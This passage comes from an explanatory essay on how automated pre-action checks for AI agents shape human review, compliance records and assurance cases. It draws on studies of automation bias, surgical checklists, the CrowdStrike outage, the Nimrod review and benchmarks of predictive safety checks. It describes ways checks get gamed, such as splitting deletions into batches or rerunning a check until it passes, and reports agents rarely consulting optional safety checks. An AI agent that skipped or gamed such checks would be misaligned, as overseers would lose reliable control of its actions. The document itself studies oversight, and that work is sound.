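After seeing the pass, the reviewers did at least one further check of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks. However, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35, and in five of those they did not realise what the evidence meant. In 23 tasks, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code.

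One task shows why generic checks were not enough. The agent had to write code that totals a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example would not necessarily expose the error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. But the participant had to suspect a problem with refunds to try that test, and a passing check gave them no reason to. One participant said of the tests and the checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

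A failed check seems to have made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task immediately before had a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a problem-free task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, and *Looks Fine to Me* presents the difference as suggestive. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may account for some of the rise.

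The experiment cannot show how much the pass contributed, because every task had automated checks. People who saw no result might have found more than 28 of the 71 defects, or they might have found the same number because defects in someone else's code are hard to spot. Difficulty clearly mattered, since the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. It also ranged from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, although those groups had only six and seven people.

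The result makes it harder to judge a review by how much the reviewer did. A company might record that its reviewer opened the details of the deletion and asked the agent to confirm that it was safe, but she might still have looked at nothing that could reveal the harm.

### When an aid does more good than harm

An automated aid can make people worse at catching what it misses and still leave fewer errors overall. The prescribing experiment gives a rough idea of how good the aid has to be. Let s be the share of unsafe medicines that the software flags. If students miss 8.3% of those it flags and 77.8% of those it does not, then

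share missed overall = 8.3% × s + 77.8% × (1 − s)

This equals the 49.1% that students missed without support when s is about 0.41. Software that flagged more than 41% of the unsafe medicines would therefore leave fewer errors than no software. If it flagged 85%, students would miss about 19% overall. They might rely more on software that good, but even if they missed everything it failed to flag, the total would rise only to 22%.

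Large clinical trials also show benefits. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial also counted the cancers that came to light between screening rounds, which would include those that both the AI and the radiologist had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so screening with AI support found more cancers without missing more.

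The benefit depends on the task. In a trial of 50 physicians working on complex written cases, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the physicians could not readily tell when to accept the model's conclusions, though the trial did not test this.

People may also get worse at working without an aid once they are used to it. When working without AI, Polish endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their centres began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so changes in the patients or the season could explain the drop. If the effect is real, a reviewer who has used a check for months may do worse without it than she did before.

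Experience protects some people from some errors. In the study by Kim and colleagues, when the AI wrongly flagged a blood vessel, the three least experienced radiologists were far less likely to rate it as definitely normal than when they read the same scan alone. The three most experienced gave that rating equally often with and without the AI. The AI also raised the share of aneurysms the whole group found from 88% to 97%, and almost all of that gain came from the least experienced readers. But the vessel ratings show only how readers responded to false flags, and the very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues still did badly when the suggestions were wrong.

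*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a general tendency to defer to machines. Four radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms from 220 women. They could see the marks made by the first reader, which was either another radiologist or an AI. When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. The radiologists corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew whether the first reader was human or AI, and 13.6% when they did not.

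These radiologists had good reason to be sceptical of the AI, because it raised more false alarms than the human first readers and because they had received a summary of its performance and common failures before the study. Most of the benefit came from removing false alarms. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first than when a human did (80.8% against 85.0%), because there were more errors to correct.

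The study gives much weaker evidence about problems the first reader failed to flag. Across AI and human first readers, the second readers overturned 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed (38%). With so few missed cancers, the difference could be chance, and Sossavi and colleagues do not report these counts separately for AI and human first readers. Their radiologists were good at rejecting specific claims by an AI they had reason to doubt, but a pass gives a reviewer no such claim to reject.

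People can also defer too much to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. A colleague's note that the deletion "looks fine" might therefore affect the retailer's reviewer as much as the simulator's pass does.

In the prescribing experiment, detection fell by a little more than half, from 51% to 22%, when the software missed the error. If a pass had the same proportional effect on reviewers of agent actions, someone as careful as Yan's participants would stop about 8 of the 30 harmful actions that passed the check in the earlier example, instead of 18. Someone who reviewed like Anthropic's testers would stop about 2 instead of 4. These estimates are rough, and the proportion, which comes from medical students, could be quite different for software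 reviewers.

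## How a check result becomes a compliance record

When the retailer's reviewer approves the deletion, the firm files her approval with the check's pass result. A manager who has to release the change, an internal auditor or a regulator may later use these records without having seen the request. They usually need to establish whether the firm followed its own procedure, and a record can show that without showing whether the deletion was safe.

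### From log entry to audit finding

Suppose the retailer lost customer data in a careless bulk edit, then adopted a rule that every bulk change by an agent must pass a pre-action check. The engineers who asked for the rule know that their simulator covers the order and billing databases, follows a change for 60 seconds, and has no copy of the warranty system. The written rule mentions only "a pre-action check", so another department can comply with a weaker check, and everyone can keep complying after the simulator is out of date.

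Managers then want to know whether teams follow the rule, so they add a required field to the change-request form, with the options "pass" and "fail". The simulator's full output might include the affected tables, a risk score and written reasoning, but the form records only "pass" or "fail". It omits even a hazard that the check found and rated as manageable, like the live power strip in Zhao and colleagues' household test.

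Next, the firm sets its software to execute a change only if the field contains "pass". To get a pass, an engineer whose change is on hold might split a large deletion into batches that each stay under the threshold, or rerun the check until it passes. The form keeps only the last result, so it doesn't show the earlier failures.

Safety documents in other industries can serve the same purpose. In the theoretical paper *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) point out that some of these documents help work start despite an organisational block, such as a contractual requirement. Such a document may be accurate, but the work goes ahead once the document exists, whether or not writing it reduced any risk.

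Finally, an auditor draws 200 of the year's bulk deletions and looks for a "pass" in the field, dated before release. All 200 have one, because the software would have held any that did not, so the audit report gives a compliance rate of 100%. If one passed bulk deletion in 61 is harmful, as in the earlier example, about three of the 200 did harm and were still counted as compliant. The rate would still be 100% if the check missed 60% of harmful deletions instead of 15%.

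This is checkbox compliance, which means meeting a requirement by completing its record, whether or not the recorded activity achieved its purpose. Nobody in the example lied, and each step has a sensible reason.

The best-known account of the last step is *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power. As auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and public services, auditors looked less at an organisation's work and more at its systems for controlling that work. Organisations responded by producing things that auditors could examine. Power calls this a ritual because it reassures outsiders even where nobody has established that it improves the work. He does not argue that auditors are dishonest or that audits have no effects.

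Producing the evidence also takes time and attention. Risk&Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management* places documents such as risk registers on the boundary between managing a risk and accounting for one's performance. It raises the possibility that the accounting crowds out the managing, but only as a research question.

Whether audits catch serious problems probably depends on what the auditors look at. Peter Bateman, on the forum of the workplace safety magazine *Safeguard*, summarises research by Ben Hutchinson which found that health and safety audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede a disaster and worked more as a source of comfort. But hospital boards in Gelderen (2017) said that internal audits helped them identify patient safety problems. Those audits included interviews and site visits, which can reveal an unsafe culture or poor teamwork, but the boards complained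 that the written reports left these findings out.

### Surgical checklists on paper and in the operating room

In surgery, researchers can directly compare a safety record with the activity it describes by watching or recording the operation. Many hospitals use a checklist based on one from the World Health Organization (WHO). The team pauses at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned procedure, and someone ticks the items on a form.

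Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found that teams at a children's hospital adhered poorly to individual checklist items, and attributed this to how the hospital had introduced the checklist. According to *Paper* (2012), a blog post about the study, the team covered only 4 of the 13 items in most operations.

Other studies show how much compliance records can differ from what happened. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a US hospital that had previously reported 97.6% compliance with a checklist. When researchers audited audio recordings, they found that the team had carried out the checklist precisely only 73.6% of the time. The two figures may be based on different definitions of compliance, so false recording may not account for the whole gap.

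The compliance rate can depend heavily on how compliance is defined. In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, 93% of patients' charts contained the checklist form, but only 22% of the checklists had every item ticked. An auditor who counted forms would report near-universal compliance even though most of the forms were incomplete. Neither figure shows whether the team discussed the ticked items.

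A ticked checklist is weak evidence that the team had the discussion it records. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) drew on interviews with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, and found that staff often documented checklists as complete when they were not. In Colorado, hospitals had reported that the checklist was standard practice. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) used trained observers to check this at ten hospitals. Their 854 observations showed wide variation between hospitals in basic steps such as introducing the team and confirming the procedure. Only 71% of the observers reported that physicians participated actively, and 9% reported that most of the team did not pay attention.

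Whether a filed form was also completed may affect patients. The gynaecological study cites research by van Klei and colleagues in which the odds of dying around the time of surgery were 56% lower when the team had completed the checklist, with no detectable reduction when it was incomplete. Completing the checklist may not explain the difference, because teams may leave more items blank in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

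In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, Brown, Bermingham and Vermeulen (2021) describe an improvement project at a hospital in Adelaide that raised use of the checklist from 3.5% to 63%. They found large differences between documented and observed data, and concluded that a hospital relying only on paper audits after the event may be unaware of serious problems.

The comparison with surgical forms fits the reviewer's approval better than the automated check. A reviewer can click to approve without having read anything. The harness runs the automated check and writes the log, so nobody can record a check that never ran. The main doubt about the automated check is whether it tested anything that mattered.

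### Assurance that an activity has not earned

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call this second problem "probative blindness". It occurs when a safety activity provides unwarranted assurance of safety. The term comes from "probative value", which is how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. They find probative blindness in both the analysis of past accidents and everyday safety work.

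The definition distinguishes probative blindness from several similar failures. A check that misses many harmful actions does not cause probative blindness if everyone who relies on the check allows for the misses. Probative blindness also differs from fraud, because people can carry out an activity honestly and still draw more confidence from it than it supports. Automation bias is a tendency in individuals who use automated systems, whereas a whole organisation can be probatively blind about a manual inspection. Probative blindness can also occur when nothing goes wrong. Even if the retailer's 41,000 accounts turn out to be safe to delete, the assurance from a simulator without a warranty system was unjustified.

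Safety engineers have also used the term more narrowly. Bishop (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a mailing-list message about an aircraft investigation, uses it to mean ignoring contrary evidence or not seeking it. That definition covers a manager who overlooks a failed test, but it fits less well when the tests all pass and could hardly have failed, as happened at the security company CrowdStrike in 2024.

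### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its security software, Falcon, and crashed about 8.5 million of them, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. An automated check had passed the update before release. No AI agent was involved, but CrowdStrike has published an unusually detailed account of why it trusted the check's result.

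Falcon's sensor, the program on each customer's computer, watches for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to it. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the sensor both automatically and manually and released them gradually, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. Between versions, the company sent out smaller files of configuration data that specified which behaviour the sensor should look for. A program called the Content Validator checked these files before publication.

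In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. Engineers would fill each of the template's fields with a pattern for the sensor to match. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 inputs listed in the template's definition and the 20 that the sensor's code supplied.

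The mismatch went unnoticed for months because engineers had put a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st and last field of all 12 automated test cases, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The template passed a stress test on 5 March, and CrowdStrike released one file of patterns that day and three more in April. These four files did not use the 21st input either, and all of them worked as expected.

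On 19 July, the company deployed two more sets of patterns, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The Content Validator compared them with the template's definition, which specified 21 inputs, and passed both. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which made it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike gives three grounds for the decision to deploy: the testing in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the earlier successful releases. The March test had passed, the validator had returned a pass, and four releases had gone well, so a release form with a field for each ground would have been complete and accurate.

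The four successful releases seem the most persuasive of the three, yet they contained no information about this flaw. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of the flaw after the releases = odds before × P(four successes | flaw) / P(four successes | no flaw)

None of the four files used the 21st input, so the mismatch could not cause a crash. The two probabilities were therefore equal for this flaw, and the odds did not change. Four hundred successful releases of the same kind would not have changed them either, though they would have been good evidence about other flaws, such as one that crashed the sensor at random.

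The validator's pass was similarly limited. It showed that the file matched the definition, but the safety of the release depended on whether it matched the sensor. A simulator that lacks the retailer's warranty system has the same weakness, because it checks the deletion against a description of the firm's systems that is wrong about a part that matters to the deletion.

Falcon also had an external certificate. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows sensor to a Microsoft programme that requires extensive testing, which is done with the newest configuration files available at the time. The certificate for a February sensor could not cover a configuration file that CrowdStrike wrote in July, but anyone who saw only the word "certified" would have had no reason to distinguish the sensor from the file.

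CrowdStrike wrote these reports to explain its own expensive failure. They leave out who approved the release and whether anyone had doubts, and "trust" may be too neat a word for a decision that nobody consciously made. The technical account is more informative, and it gives little reason to abandon automated checks. Several of CrowdStrike's remedies were further checks, including one that counts the inputs when engineers build the sensor and one that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. The company also began releasing configuration files in stages.

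### A safety case for an aircraft everyone thought was safe

The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, had been flying for about 30 years when its safety case was written, a much longer record than the few months of successful releases CrowdStrike's engineers had. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009.

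BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, drew up most of the safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. According to the Review, those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long, and the work became a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems handed over its part in 2004, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. The Ministry's project team accepted the work, and QinetiQ, the consultancy acting as independent adviser, did not stop it.

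Leaking fuel reaching a very hot air duct probably destroyed XV230, and the safety case failed to deal with that danger. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work on the safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The team's procedure could have found the hazard, but the people carrying it out already believed they knew the answer.

Their belief rested on more evidence than CrowdStrike's four releases provided. Three decades of flights give some evidence about how often a Nimrod catches fire, but much less about a rare combination of leak and ignition. A safety case is meant to look for hazards that have not yet caused an accident, so using the flight record to reassure the people writing it defeats its purpose.

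In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion. They worry that safety cases for the most advanced AI models could also become paper safety. They argue that much of the work on these cases presents a model as safe to release because the developer's tests at the end of development found no problem. By contrast, an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument. They credit AI researchers with rigorous evaluation methods and do not accuse them of setting out to write confirmatory documents.

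Nimrod is a single case, and critics of safety cases cite it often, as *Ethical Assurance* (2021) acknowledges. It is hard to establish whether safety cases generally prevent accidents, because statistically meaningful data are difficult to obtain and, in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, the effect of a safety case is hard to separate from that of the surrounding culture. The Nimrod Review is strong evidence that a safety case can become paperwork, but it cannot show how often this happens.

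### How European law treats the substitution

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

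The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and these duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A firm therefore has to check the current timetable before it treats Article 14 as binding.

The retailer's agent would probably fall outside Article 14 anyway, because tidying a customer database is not among the Act's high-risk uses. Where the article does apply, the duty to keep people aware of automation bias can itself become a checkbox exercise. A firm could give its reviewers an hour of training, record their attendance and show an auditor the list. Sánchez's example of the AI-trained physicians suggests that even a longer course may not be enough.

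The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to meet their payments. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision.

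The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could deny having decided anything, and the lender, which formally made the decision, could not explain how the agency had calculated the score. There could be a similar gap between the supplier of a pre-action check, who only reports a result, and a reviewer who relies on that result to approve an action without knowing what the check covers.

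The ruling concerns decisions about individual people, so it does not apply to most agent actions. A customer might be able to invoke it if the retailer's agent closed her account and cancelled her warranty, but it would not cover a test run or a file edit.

Heavy reliance would also be harder to prove for a pass than for a bad credit score. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every instance, which is fairly direct evidence of reliance. Almost every passed action is approved too, but this doesn't prove reliance, because a careful reviewer would also have a high approval rate.

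### What the records are good for

The simplest defence of a compulsory record is that it makes people run the check. Suppose the retailer's teams checked only a random half of their agents' actions. In the earlier example, 200 of 100,000 proposed actions are harmful and the check misses 15% of the harmful actions it tests. A reviewer as careful as Yan's participants would approve about 40 of the 100 harmful actions that were not checked. She would also approve about 6 of the 15 that passed the check, assuming the pass did not affect her judgement, for a total of about 46.

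If the rule makes every action go through the check, only 30 harmful actions pass. Even if the reviewer stops looking, that is fewer harmful actions than before. If she keeps looking as carefully as before, the number falls to about 12. The rule is therefore worth having either way, but the firm loses much of the rule's benefit when a pass replaces her review.

This assumes that a compulsory check works as well as a voluntary one. Engineers who need a pass may learn to split their deletions or rerun the check, which would raise its miss rate. If the rate rose from 15% to above 23% and the reviewer had stopped looking, more than 46 harmful actions would get through and the firm would have been better off without the rule.

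Records may also deter carelessness, because a person who signs for a check can expect questions if something goes wrong. The surgical studies suggest that this effect has limits. The hospital staff Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed often recorded incomplete checklists as complete, even though a false entry in a hospital can have serious consequences.

The case for keeping records is strongest after an accident. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose keeping a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation and the decision to the action and its effects, with a minimum set of fields at each stage. CrowdStrike's investigation shows how such detail helps. Within three weeks, the company could publish the dates of the earlier releases, the number of test cases and the contents of the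 field that had hidden the fault.

The retailer could do the same if its record included the simulator's version, the databases it covered and how far ahead it looked. If customers complained about cancelled warranties, an investigator could find out in an afternoon that the simulator hadn't covered the warranty system, then search for other deletions that had passed with the same gap. If the record contained only "pass", she would have to reconstruct the simulator as it was that day, which would be possible only if someone had kept a copy.

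## What an assurance argument needs before it can rest on passed checks

An engineer at the retailer could also use these records to argue that the agent is safe. In an assurance case, he would have to state exactly what the records are supposed to establish and why they establish it.

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. In their safety-case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) define a claim as an assertion about a property of the system. Evidence is the factual material the case starts from, and an argument explains why the evidence justifies a claim. A broad claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is usually too vague for evidence to support or refute directly, so engineers break it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one.

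The engineer's top claim is that the customer-records agent causes no irreversible data loss. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) treats each claim as a statement that an object has a property in a certain environment. The engineer has named an object and a property but no environment, so he adds "in the retailer's live systems".

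His evidence is a month of passed checks. Suppose the agent proposed all 100,000 actions in the earlier table in September, so the log holds 99,430 passes and 570 blocks. He argues that the check predicted no harm from any action that ran, so the agent lost no data.

### What a month of passes measures

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter way of building assurance cases, in which every step has to follow logically from the claims below it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates two claims that people tend to conflate when they cite evidence. A claim about "something measured" describes what the evidence is, and a claim about "something useful" describes what the evidence means.

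In the retailer's case, the measured claim is that the check returned "no harm predicted" for 99,430 of the actions it tested in September, and the log is good evidence for it. The useful claim is that none of those actions caused irreversible data loss. The engineer infers the useful claim from the measured one without giving a reason, and in this invented example 30 of the passed actions did harm.

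Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the count missed planes with heavy engine damage because they had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

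A reader could misread the retailer's log in the same way. The simulator has no copy of the warranty system, so it could not have predicted harm there. If all 570 blocks involved order and billing records, a reader might conclude from the lack of warranty blocks that the agent handles warranties safely.

One way to test evidence is to ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several measures of this, including one that the statistician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking:

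weight of evidence = log [P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)]

In the earlier example, the check passes 99.6% of harmless actions and 15% of harmful ones. A pass is therefore useful evidence that a particular deletion is harmless, because it is about 6.6 times as likely if the deletion is harmless as if it is harmful. But if the only possible harm is in the warranty system, the simulator is equally likely to pass a harmful deletion and a harmless one. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm 0, so the pass has no weight as evidence, just as CrowdStrike's earlier releases had none about the hidden mismatch.

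More passes would not help much, because after a month of them, the engineer would expect another month of passes whether or not the agent was losing warranty records. Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for a different kind of evidence. Before the backups expire, the engineer could ask each department whether it has needed any of the deleted records.

The top claim also covers the future. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. The retailer has weaker evidence than that, because a month of passed checks is not necessarily a month without failures.

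### Six claims behind a pass

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that concluding a software test process is sound requires a sound way of judging the results, a sound procedure, and proof that the tested software is the software in use. The retailer's engineer needs to establish similar claims before his passed checks can support his top claim. The table pairs each claim with a defeater, a stated reason to doubt it.

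| Supporting claim | Defeater |
|---|---|
| Every relevant action went through the check. | A standing rule lets the agent's clean-up script delete records unchecked. |
| The simulator matched the real system. | The simulator has no copy of the warranty system. |
| The check detects the harms that matter. | The check has no rule about records the firm must keep for tax. |
| The simulation covered a long enough period. | The simulation stops after 60 seconds, but a billing job needs the accounts at the end of the month. |
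| The harness executed the action that the check tested. | The deletion ran four hours after the check, when the same command selected different accounts. |
| Harmless steps did not add up to a harmful result. | The agent moved records to a temporary table on Monday and emptied all temporary tables on Friday. |

In the last defeater, two correct passes can end in a permanent loss. On Monday, the simulator correctly reported that moving the records lost nothing, because they still existed in the temporary table. On Friday, the agent emptied the tables that the firm's rules classed as disposable, including that one. A check that tested Friday's action without accounting for Monday's would pass it.

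Engineers classify defeaters by what they attack. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), a rebutting defeater gives a reason a claim may be false, an undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater identifies a flaw in the inference. A customer's complaint that her records have vanished would rebut the top claim. A six-hour gap in the log would undermine the evidence. The defeaters in the table undercut the inference from passed checks to safety, because that inference can fail even if every log entry is accurate.

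A defeater needs enough detail for someone else to investigate it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for raising it, the assumptions behind it and its potential impact. For the missing warranty system, the engineer could write that the simulator covers only the order and billing databases, that he assumes warranty records depend on customer accounts, and that a wrong deletion could permanently cancel five-year warranties. *Defeater Cards* also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. An engineer could make a case look well tested by filling it with doubts that are easy to dismiss, such as the chance that the simulator was switched off.

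In Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as unsupported as soon as someone attaches a defeater to it. If an investigation refutes the defeater, the claim is supported again, and the record of the investigation can stay in the case for later reviewers. If the investigation confirms the defeater, the engineers have to change the case or the system, unless they judge the flaw insignificant and list it as a residual doubt. They also have to consider the combined effect of these doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of code-analysis warnings that people have to judge by hand. Ten of these might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

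The top claim may still be true after a defeater is confirmed, since the agent may never have destroyed a warranty record. But the passed checks cannot show that, so the engineer needs other evidence to keep the claim.

Two of the supporting claims depend mainly on how the retailer runs its systems. One is that the simulator matches the live system. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a tool for judging test results. Engineers had validated the tool on the previous version of a system, and that validation was worthless for the requirements that had since changed. If the retailer's engineers compared the simulator with the live databases in March and the firm restructured the databases in June, checks passed in September have the same weakness.

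The argument also needs to show that the harness executed the action the check had tested. The harness could store the 41,000 account numbers with the pass, then refuse to delete any account that isn't on the list or has changed since the check. Without this rule, a customer who places an order while the request waits for approval could still lose her account.

The list of six may be incomplete. It assumes, for example, that the harness really stopped the 570 blocked actions. Murugesan and colleagues give the example of a father deciding whether a student is a safe driver. The case includes claims about the student's record and testimonials from people who know him, but nothing about the condition of his car. Because of such gaps, Bloomfield and Rushby require an explicit side-claim that the list is complete, with its own justification. While a case is being developed, they allow a placeholder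 that reads "something missing here", so that nobody mistakes the case for a finished argument.

### How predictive checks performed

Zhao and colleagues gave agents tasks under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no predictive check. In the second, it could consult a world model before acting but was free to ignore its prediction. In the third, the harness ran the check on every eligible action, blocked those the check flagged as too risky, and checked each revised action again.

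Four language models served as agents on two benchmarks, and by default each also made its own predictions. HarnessAudit has digital office tasks with rules about which tools, records and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench has simulated household tasks. The table gives the HarnessAudit scores, out of 100. Safety adherence falls when an agent breaks the rules, and task completion gives credit for partly finished work.

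| Agent | Safety, no check | Safety, optional check | Safety, enforced check | Completion, no check | Completion, enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The enforced check improved safety adherence for all four agents, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points. The smallest gain may be partly noise, because Qwen's safety score without a check varied from 76.8 to 78.8 across the three comparisons in which Zhao and colleagues used it as the baseline. The gains for Qwen, GLM and GPT are well above that 2-point spread. Agents used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the enforced check as without a check.

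The household results were less encouraging. With the enforced check, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents, from 23.0% to 22.4% for Qwen, from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM and from 27.5% to 26.0% for GPT. A retailer that wants to cite such a study would need one whose tasks resemble its own agent's work.

#### Were the relevant actions checked?

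The optional check did little to improve safety, likely in part because agents often did not use it. They consulted it at least once in only 25% to 47% of office runs and 0% to 16% of household runs. Even a run with one consultation could contain many unchecked actions.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reluctance. Some models used an optional simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions they requested. In the interactive tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so poor predictions cannot explain why most models did slightly worse on average with access to it. Those tasks were mostly games, navigation and handling objects, and the researchers measured success rather than safety.

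An engineer therefore cannot count passes and assume that they cover the agent's work. In OpenAI's example, most of the actions never reached the reviewing agent. The retailer's engineer would have to compare the check's log with the database's record of deletions and explain every deletion that has no matching pass.

#### Did the check detect harm?

On recorded sessions, the prediction models that Zhao and colleagues tested could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many risky actions. Risk recall, the share of risky actions that the model identified, is more relevant than overall accuracy and equals one minus the miss rate. Zhao and colleagues plot recall as curves without giving exact values, so the engineer could not copy a miss rate from the study into his case. He would need an estimate for his own check anyway.

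Zhao and colleagues tested each model both with the full policy for the task and with only the rules they had extracted from a subset of sessions. In the household tasks, they also tried general safety advice alone. High accuracy with weak recall was especially common in the household tasks when the model lacked the full policy. In the retailer example, the simulator might similarly predict correctly which records the deletion will remove and still pass it, because nobody gave it the tax rule that requires the firm to keep them.

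A better safety score does not establish that a check detects harm, because an agent that can hardly act has few opportunities to break rules. In the same study, Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions, so that the check blocked actions the model predicted were safe and passed those it predicted were risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the unreversed predictions, while its task completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini had a perfect safety score of 100 but a task completion score of only 4.7.

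The retailer could get a similar result if its check blocked most deletions. Data loss would fall, and the engineer might credit the simulator's predictions even though blocking deletions at random would have worked as well. He should report any fall in losses together with how much of its work the agent completed.

#### Was the horizon long enough?

Predictions tended to get worse further ahead. In the office tasks, Zhao and colleagues asked models to judge the current action and each of the next five. Several models' recall dropped sharply after the current action, even where accuracy stayed fairly stable. Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall at every later step than for the current action in all four set-ups. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept comparatively stable recall when it judged the later steps directly.

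These results apply only partly to the retailer's problem. To judge a later step, a model had to predict both what the agent would do next and whether it would be harmful. A check that runs before every action can wait for the next action and test it then. But in the month-end billing job, the harm follows from a deletion that has already happened, without any further action by the agent. The study did not measure such delayed effects separately, so it gives the engineer a reason to doubt long forecasts but no estimate of how often a 60-second simulation misses harm.

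#### Did safe steps stay safe together?

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions with real trials. Before each checked action ran, the harness executed it in a separate copy of the environment and assessed the result against the available safety rules. This should have helped a great deal if prediction errors were the main problem.

Sandbox trials did not improve safety scores over ordinary predictions for two of the three agents tested. Qwen scored 84.7 with sandbox trials and 85.1 with ordinary predictions, while GLM scored 73.8 and 74.5. Gemini did much better with the sandbox, scoring 82.4 against 72.2. None of the three came close to a perfect score, so violations continued even though the harness had tried out the checked actions beforehand.

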